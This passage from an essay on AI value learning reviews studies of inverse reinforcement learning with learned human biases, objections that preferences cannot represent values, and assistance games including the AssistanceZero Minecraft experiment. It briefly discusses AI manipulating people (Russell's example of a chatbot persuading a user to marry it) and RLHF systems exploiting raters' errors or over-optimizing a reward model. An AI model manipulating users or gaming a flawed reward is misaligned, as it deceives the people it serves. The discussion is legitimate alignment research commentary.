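| How the learner modeled the demonstrator | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal except for random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes random errors | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned network, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
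| Learned network, no rewards known, optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learned network, no rewards known, no optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning program that assumes near-optimal planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural planner's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit, because an exact program did much better on the optimal demonstrator, but this seems too pessimistic. Although the exact program did well on most demonstrators that made no random errors, it failed badly on some of the others and averaged well below both successful learned networks. Better neural planners could also remove much of the inaccuracy.

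The failure of the learner without an optimal start is more worrying, because that learner predicted behavior best. In new mazes with the same rewards, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, against 63.6% for the version with an optimal start, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Christiano described this situation, in which a learner gets better at predicting someone without getting better at inferring what she wants.

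Both successful versions needed information that the demonstrations didn't contain, either some known rewards or the assumption that the demonstrator was nearly optimal. They also assumed that a demonstrator had the same biases in every maze, whereas real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

Biases can even help a learner infer rewards if it knows about them. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper on reward inference, gives the example of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell from her path which one she prefers. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one.

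### Whether preferences can represent values

Even a perfect model of human error would not answer a more basic objection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that IRL, RLHF and DPO all assume that a reward function can represent what people want. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that these preferences change with context and over time, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale.

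Suppose the commuter has to choose between a better-paid job and one near her aging father, and that she would pick each half the time. The Bradley-Terry model treats the jobs as equally good. If they were, a small raise that added one point to the first job's value would make her pick it 73% of the time. But she may still pick each job half the time after the raise, because she has no set rate at which she would trade time with her father for money. In that case, no single score for each job would explain her choices.

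Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trades. The record fits that view, since most drivers can weigh minutes against tolls. But none of these projects tried to learn broader values, so the record can't show whether the method would fail on them.

As an alternative, they want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and they want everyone affected to help negotiate those standards. Written rubrics are a small step in this direction, although a rubric that one company writes for itself isn't a negotiated standard. The proposal is attractive for systems that serve many people, but a machine still has to learn what people mean by a standard such as "considerate," and people can misjudge that too.

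### Was Russell's version ever tested?

Defenders of value learning can reasonably dismiss part of the record, because faster algorithms have reduced the computation that inverse reinforcement learning requires, and neural networks have reduced the need for hand-designed features.

They can also reply that deployed systems made little use of uncertainty about the reward. Google Maps, Motional's planners and InstructGPT each fitted a single reward and then optimized it. Russell explains that uncertainty about the objective changes a machine's behavior only if the machine can still receive evidence about it. Otherwise the machine might as well act on the average of the possible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the same for a robot whose teacher has stopped teaching. So systems that learn a reward and then freeze it are weak evidence about machines that would keep seeking information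 about the objective.

Assistance games remained too small to provide much better evidence. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. But *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier games still had fewer than 20 possible goals, and it introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

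Their game takes place in a version of Minecraft. A person can see the blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only what the person does. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. In AssistanceZero, one part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. A separate tree search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's action.

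Training the assistants also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and tried several ways to model them. In ten minutes, real people finished 80% of the house, while models that only maximized reward finished almost all of it. The best behavior-cloning models finished only about 40%, apparently because their errors compounded. A model that combined cloning with planning finished 75% and still predicted people's actions well. Assistants trained with the reward-maximizing models performed worst, which is direct evidence that a wrong model of people makes an assistant less useful.

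Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the finished assistant with two that learned by imitation. They tested all three with the simulated person and two of the three with 16 real participants, who also worked with a human expert.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness rating by participants, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
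| Imitates builders | 240 | 2.3% | Not tested |
| Imitates builders, then an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | Not tested | Not tested | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and someone removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

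The AssistanceZero study is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work with real people, but its comparison put imitation at a disadvantage. Only half of the 18 recorded sessions included an expert assistant to copy, while AssistanceZero could practice in a simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include an RLHF baseline because they thought people would find it too hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

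The result also does not address the hardest part of value learning. During training, the program had the correct blueprint for every house, so the network could learn to predict goals from labeled examples. Nobody can provide similar examples that pair people's behavior with their true values. The participants also knew exactly what they were supposed to build, whereas someone deciding how to live or how to run a city rarely has such a clear goal.

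Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, as future work, applying the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model that knew the task would judge the result. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and fooling the user wouldn't earn it a high score. The plan is promising, but its success depends on how closely the simulated user resembles real ones and how accurate the judge is.

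In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell said that assistance games were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT, and that researchers needed to understand how real people depart from rationality. The following year he and Dragan co-wrote *AssistanceZero* with others, which presents assistance games as a workable alternative to RLHF. Shallow Review's list of work on assistive agents also includes two projects that Dragan worked on, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their titles suggest a different approach. Helping people keep their options open could avoid some of the ambiguity about what they want, though someone would still have to decide which options matter.

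### Do imitation and RLHF avoid these failures?

In the long run, the computation IRL requires matters little for alignment compared with reward ambiguity, wrong models of people and poor transfer. These three problems are most serious in new situations and on tasks that people do badly, which is where value learning would be most useful.

Reward ambiguity does no harm to behavior cloning in familiar situations. In new situations, the demonstrations no longer determine what the system should do, so its behavior depends on how the network generalizes, and there is no explicit reward to inspect. Cloning also needs no model of human error, but only because it copies errors without correcting them.

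Russell also objects that a system trained to imitate people who pursue goals will probably acquire similar goals and pursue them for itself, as the coffee-loving robot would. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. The concern is reasonable, but the example is weak evidence for it, because a model could produce such a conversation by continuing a familiar kind of story, without having a lasting goal.

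RLHF addresses more of the problem because comparisons can cover behavior that no demonstration shows. But it can still treat raters' shared errors as preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that if raters mistake an unhelpful answer for a helpful one, training will encourage more answers like it. The transfer problem also returns as over-optimization when the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

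Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons on the answers that went wrong. This resembles an assistance game because they keep getting evidence about what people want after fitting the first reward. But the developers decide when to ask for that evidence, whereas in Russell's proposal the machine would have its own incentive to ask before acting.
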